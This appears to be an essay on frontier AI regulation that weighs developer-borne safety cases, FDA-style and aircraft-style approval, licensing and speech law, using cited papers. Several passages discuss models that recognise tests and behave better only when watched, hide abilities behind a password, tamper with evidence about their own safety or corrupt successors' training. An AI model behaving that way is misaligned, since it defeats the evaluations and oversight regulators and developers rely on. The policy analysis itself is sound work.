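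Even so, Williams and Freund ended up with a fairly positive view of the new policy, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old promise had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards.

Honesty doesn't solve the problem of competition, however, because every company can make the same argument. Three developers who would each pause only if the other two did may all keep releasing models that none of them thinks anyone should release. That is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic agrees that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Williams and Freund think the company should therefore push harder for regulation.

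### Does the burden amount to a ban?

A common objection to putting the burden on developers is that nobody can prove a frontier model safe. People can use a general-purpose model in more ways than anyone can test, and researchers don't know what a proof of safety would look like. On this view, a law that required proof would in effect ban frontier models. If officials accepted less, they might just collect thousands of pages of paperwork, or make developers prove something narrow that has little to do with safety.

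The objection is correct about a rule like Blackwelder's, under which a developer must show that no damage will occur. But regulators of dangerous industries don't normally ask for that. A nuclear plant always has some chance of leaking radiation, and its operator must show that the chance is low enough.

Regulators could likewise state how much risk they will accept from a frontier model. British safety regulation uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop adding safeguards when the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, because multiplying probability by severity gives an infinite risk if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction. But the principle doesn't fully avoid the problem, because no safeguard would be too expensive if the harm really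 is infinite.

A numerical limit would be clearer, but developers could not verify it directly. Suppose a regulator accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. By the rule of thumb for samples with no failures, showing that a model met this limit would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. A developer would instead have to estimate the probability of each step toward a catastrophe and combine those probabilities, so the regulator would mostly be judging estimates.

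Companies haven't set clear limits for themselves either. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Their overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The scores predate Anthropic's current policy, and they measure written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

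There is also no common standard to borrow. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk standards were written for systems that do one narrow job. They list deciding what risk to accept as an open problem in the field.

Another way to avoid demanding certainty is to compare a new model with those already available. If a rival's model gives novices the same help, blocking the new one prevents little harm. But the total risk can rise if each developer compares its model with the latest one. After ten releases, each only 10% riskier than the last, the risk would be about 2.6 times the original level. A fixed baseline would prevent this. Anthropic suggests one in its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, where the baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

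A developer can also limit its safety claim to particular users or conditions. It may be able to show that a model is safe for 200 laboratories whose staff it has checked, or for the public with the biology filters on, even if it can't show that the model is safe for unrestricted use. Anthropic already exempts some vetted customers from its filters. This approach works only while the developer controls access. It would be little help to a developer that publishes a model's weights, because users could run the model without the filters.

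These replies show that putting the burden on developers need not amount to a ban. For example, Anthropic judged that it could rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4. Whether a particular model could pass depends on the standard of proof and on how good the evidence can get. Good evidence about whether a model deceives its developers may be getting harder to obtain.

### Models that recognise tests

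A developer might find that, in simulated workplace tasks, its new model takes fewer improper actions than the last one but shows more signs of recognising tests. The model may have become better behaved, or it may behave better when it suspects a simulation, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and a test passes every safe model and catches 80% of dangerous ones. A pass raises the chance that the model is safe to about 95%. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, and a pass raises the chance to only 87%. Under a 90% standard of proof, the developer could release the model after a pass in the first case but not in the second.

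Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to argue that its models won't commit sabotage, partly because models might detect and manipulate tests. It also expects that AI systems may do much of the research behind future risk assessments. Developers would then have to check whether a model had tampered with the evidence about its own safety.

Tests can also understate or overstate a model's abilities for simpler reasons. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more. But a model that can browse the web may look up the answers, which makes it seem more capable than it is.

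### Models used inside companies

A safety case that covers only public release can miss risks that begin earlier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use highly capable models internally to write code, evaluate other models and generate training data. A model with harmful goals could put flaws into that code or corrupt the training of its successors. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify which facts about the models to disclose.

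Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long these models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tried to get a model to fool their monitors. Developers could give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in private. Outside checks can find faults. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

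Outsiders without access have to take a company's word. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* says that a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". In the biology example, a reviewer without access could not check the claim that nobody can run the model without its filters.

### How developers build safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to rely on testers having found nothing wrong with the finished model. This can be the same mistake as treating the inconclusive trial of 20 novices as proof of safety.

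Under their alternative, developers would start the safety case before training and keep updating it until they retire the model. For biological weapons, they would consider what dangerous material is in the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add safeguards for requests that still get through. Someone at the company would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the developers would record each step.

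Their criticism is fair, but the remedy may work less well for AI than for aircraft. Engineers understand fairly well why a wing holds, while AI developers often can't explain why a change in training altered a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft. Feakins and colleagues also don't estimate how much each measure in their weapons example would reduce the risk, which a regulator would need to know.

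Another danger is that people writing a safety case will look only for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". Some researchers have proposed that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British defence ministry have considered risk cases and rejected them. But engineers proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, so their rejection is weak evidence against using both. A developer has strong reasons to want its own safety case to succeed, and paying a separate team to argue against release would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

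## Would approval like that for drugs work for frontier models?

In October 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). Three months earlier, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

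In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the conditions that make drug approval workable also exist for frontier models. Carpenter also led the research on the FDA's deadlines. In their account, approval regulation combines the power to require tests with the power to refuse permission, and each makes the other more effective. A company tests a drug to the FDA's standard because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also wants to keep the agency's trust, since its newest drugs usually earn the most and it will soon need approval for the next one.

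### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Unlike a drug, which has a fixed formula, a model can keep changing. Its developer can retrain it, and a customer can fine-tune it or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Any of these changes can make it more dangerous. If every change needed approval, the regulator would have far too many applications to review, but if none did, the model in use might soon differ from the one it approved. Changes also make evidence harder to collect. The FDA can combine the records of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an accident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

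With AI, it is also less clear which company should apply for approval. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may add or remove safeguards, yet know too little about the model to test it properly. AI also has few equivalents of the doctors and insurers who give drug regulators a lot of help. Doctors decide which patients receive a drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for unapproved treatments.

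Carpenter and Ezell think uncertainty about harm is a deeper problem. Drug researchers know to check the liver, and they can estimate from trials how often a drug damages it. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model causing a catastrophe, and some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone, so testers wouldn't look for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever someone can imagine the end of the world.

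Harm from a model can also spread beyond its users. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, so the FDA can limit the danger by starting with a small trial on volunteers. If a model helped someone release a virus, most of the victims would never have used the model or agreed to any risk.

A regulator has to know what companies are doing. Even drug companies often fall behind on the studies they promise. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further. AI developers also have reasons to keep information to themselves. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but no similar workforce examines AI developers.

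Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established warning signs of catastrophe. They conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but not that approval is impossible.

### What regulators could still borrow

The FDA gained its power to block new drugs as scientists got better at testing them, and Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop similarly. Officials could learn how to define a model from registration rules, and which harms to test for from incident reports. Countries could also learn from each other. European drug regulators were once less strict than the FDA but later moved closer to its standards, even though people often expect countries to compete by weakening their rules.

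The weakness of this approach, as Carpenter and Ezell admit, is that the worst accidents may leave no chance to apply the lesson. A regulator could partly avoid this by first requiring approval where it can already test for the danger. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) proposes starting with hacking, because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. It supports mandatory review there because a voluntary system can't bind a reckless developer. Hacking is a sensible place to start, but a hacking score measures only what a model can do. The regulator would still have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough and whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

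### A design based on aircraft approval

*Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) sets out a complete approval system based mainly on how the US government certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. The company would need permission from a new federal agency before training the model and again before deploying it.

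| Stage | What the developer provides | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planned amount of computing | Exempt projects below the threshold |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Refuse permission to train |
| During training | Test results from intermediate versions | Pause the training |
| Before deployment | Results of agreed experiments, with an argument that they meet each requirement | Refuse, or allow only certain uses |
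| After deployment | Incident reports and new tests | Suspend or withdraw permission |

The developer has a reason to forecast honestly. If it overestimates the model's capabilities, it pays for safeguards it didn't need, and if it underestimates them, the agency may pause the training run.

While the model trains, the agency and the developer would write a list of requirements called the certification basis. In aviation these lists are very precise. For example, the power supply for emergency lights must keep them bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. New designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Salvador suggests that a public chatbot might have to score low enough on a test for biased answers, and that the agency could add a requirement if a model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself.

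After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without saying which. Salvador cites Volkswagen, whose software in 11 million cars cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. A developer could similarly make a model hide its abilities until someone enters a password. A model that recognises tests might even hide its abilities without its developer intending it.

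Salvador rates the obstacles to the plan as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep", with deep ones needing much more work before approval can succeed. The five deep obstacles are secret or unapproved deployment, writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, the declining usefulness of a computing threshold, and the risk of slowing American companies down. Engineers know a lot about why aircraft crash, so a plane that meets every requirement on its list is probably safe. An AI agency couldn't yet be as confident in its list, however precise the requirements were.

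The agency would often have to lower the computing threshold as smaller models became more capable. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters was outperforming Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Each time the agency lowered the threshold, more companies would have to apply, including smaller ones, and the agency would need more staff.

### Moving from notice to approval

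A government could approach the same goal gradually. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with four duties to share information and suggests how each could become stricter as the risks grow.

| Starting duty | Possible later duty |
|---|---|
| Notify the government before a large training run | Submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission to train |
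| Describe how the company protects its models from theft | Meet fixed security standards |
| Report large data centres | Accept usage checks and inspections |
| Share the results of safety tests | Accept independent tests, and get permission to release |

Some of the checks could be done without revealing much about a company's work. In one proposal, an auditor sends coded messages to random chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be being used for an unreported training run.

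Salvador's system would put the burden of justification on developers from the start, while Belfield's would shift it to them over time. Belfield's fits Carpenter and Ezell's argument better, because officials would gain experience before they had to refuse approval. The European Union has already taken the first step, since it requires developers to notify it of models above its threshold.

But Belfield doesn't define how capable models must become before the stricter duties apply, so a government could easily stay at the notice stage long after it should have moved on. Lawmakers could prevent this by writing the trigger into the law. For example, the law could require permission to release models once independent testers find that any model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon.

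### Delay, incumbents and capture

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (R Street Institute, 2023), Thierer and Chilson object that developers update AI systems every week or even every day, so a formal audit could be out of date before the auditors finished it, and that each required signature would give opponents of AI another chance to block progress. A regulator could avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on which updates need no new approval, as the FDA does for some AI devices. A legal deadline would limit the delay for new models, though drug reviewers may make worse decisions when they hurry to meet one. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. For a model that could do irreversible harm, letting the developer ask a court to order a decision would be safer than treating silence as approval.

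Thierer and Chilson also argue that established companies would help write the rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs. Their article was partly a response to a 2023 Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The danger is real, although a company can support a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about it. Salvador considers the burden on small firms a shallow problem. That seems too optimistic, because a computing threshold protects small firms only until they try to catch up with the leaders. Public funding for the required tests would help those firms.

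Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, also worries people who want stricter rules. The AI Now Institute likes the idea of making companies check their systems before release, but warns that an agency modelled on the FDA could be open to capture and settle for "check-box certification". Independent testers who publish their results would make capture easier to notice.

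Thierer and Chilson also doubt that one agency could have the right expertise, since AI in transport has little in common with AI in music. They would have each use regulated by the agency that already knows the field. This is a good argument against a single licence for all AI, and the benefits office's chatbot probably doesn't need a national AI regulator. It is a weaker argument against approval for frontier models, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

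### Political control of releases

A government that can block a model can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) identifies this danger in the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The tests are secret, and the order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access or limit how long they can have a model to themselves. The article warns that making the process mandatory could further entrench the largest companies.

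Making that particular process mandatory could well do so. But OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, with no published standard, which shows that a government can control releases without a licensing law. A law could leave officials with less freedom than they have now if it required published criteria, deadlines, written reasons for refusal and court review.

Published criteria would let a developer know what to prove and let outsiders compare decisions. The required result would have to be public, but the test questions could stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to answer them. A written reason would let a judge see whether officials had refused a model because it failed a test or because of its answers about the president. Deadlines would stop officials from blocking a model by leaving the application unanswered.

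Court review would probably work better against repeated abuse than against a single delay. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and a model could be out of date by the time its developer won in court. The possibility of losing would still give officials a reason to keep proper records.

### Is a licence a restraint on speech?

In the United States, the Constitution may require most of these safeguards. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint if courts regard the model, or what it produces, as speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether either is speech.

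*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) expects courts to treat the parts of a model differently. The First Amendment probably protects training code, because engineers write it and discuss it with each other. It probably doesn't protect the weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads as a message. Courts would probably protect the text a model produces as the user's speech, so a developer could argue that blocking a model also blocks what its users want to say with it.

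If a court agreed, it would probably treat the licence as an administrative prior restraint. The law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify any refusal.

That last condition conflicts with how drug approval works. The FDA can refuse a drug because the company's evidence is inconclusive, but under this doctrine a developer could release its model if the evidence about safety were inconclusive. Congress could still give developers the burden of production, by making them run tests and hand over the results, but the government would bear the burden of persuasion.

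The government can avoid this result if courts find the rule content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the speech is about. Testing whether a model can break into a server looks more like regulating conduct, while testing whether it explains how to grow a deadly virus is harder to separate from content. If a rule depends on content, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

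Mark and Scher think a rule aimed at catastrophic risks could survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more easily convinced of the danger of biological weapons than of the danger of losing control of AI. But *Holder* concerned help for organisations that the government had already designated as terrorist, whereas most people who use a frontier model are harmless. Courts might therefore be less willing to accept the comparison than Mark and Scher hope.

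A complete ban on releasing models would be harder to defend than a licence. Courts might apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher also expect an agency would need a new law from Congress to license models, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

### Models that nobody can recall

Approval before release is most valuable for models with open weights, because the agency can't later suspend them, restrict their uses or let their permission expire. If someone finds a way to make such a model more capable, the method can be used on every existing copy.

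The tests would also have to be harder. Salvador wants testers to use whatever methods will be available to users after release. For an open model, this includes retraining it to remove its safeguards, so a refusal to answer dangerous questions would be weak evidence of safety. The developer would need to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability or that users couldn't easily restore it.

The threshold formula for release shows how much this could raise the standard of proof. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would bring $10 million of benefit if it is safe, and would do $10 million of harm before its developer could shut it off if it is unsafe. The regulator should approve it if the chance that it is safe is above 50%. If the developer publishes the weights and the harm can grow to $100 million, the threshold rises to about 91%. Open release can also bring more benefit,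 because anyone can study and adapt the model, and that would lower the threshold somewhat.

### Models used before release

Keeping a drug off the market prevents it from harming patients, but refusing to approve a model's release would not by itself stop thieves from stealing it or its developer from using it internally. A long review might even help the developer by giving it more time as the model's only user.

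This is why Salvador would require permission before training and before internal use. But a company could secretly copy the finished model for its own engineers, and an agency that can easily detect a huge training run may not notice the copy. Salvador's main answer is to protect and reward whistleblowers. An employee exposed Volkswagen's cheating to regulators, and the US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

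Even if companies were honest, the rule would be hard to write. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, says testing models before they help build their successors is more practical than banning self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria. Lorica, a sceptic of new regulation, also asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves part of the training process. If it did, ordinary engineering could need a licence. A better trigger might be how much the model does without human review, which an inspector could check in the company's records.

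### Developers in other countries

If the FDA refuses a drug, Americans are mostly safe from it even if other countries allow it. Refusing to approve an AI model would protect them much less, because someone abroad could still use it to attack American computers or start a pandemic. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs.

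Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which 178 of the 193 UN members had joined. It would set standards for frontier AI and check that countries followed them. Countries without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, because only a few companies make those chips and the equipment to produce them.

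The plan depends on frontier models still needing huge numbers of imported chips. If a country learns to make its own, or researchers find ways to train models with far fewer, the threat loses its force. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case, and expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. Until then, a national approval law could cover models that foreign companies sell in the country, but it could do little about weights that people download from abroad.

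### What the public thinks

In a January 2022 poll, 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. The AI Now Institute quotes this result from a paper on frontier AI regulation by Anderljung and colleagues. The poll predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of opinion today. The quoted passage also omits the question's wording, and "certain AI systems" could mean anything from medical software to a model that can design weapons.

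The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll asked about superintelligence, so it doesn't show whether people want drug-style approval for frontier models. Someone could want developers to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe but oppose licensing today's models, or trust scientists but not a government agency. A better poll would name the kind of model and the authority that decides, and ask whether people would still want approval to be required if it meant waiting a year for a useful product.
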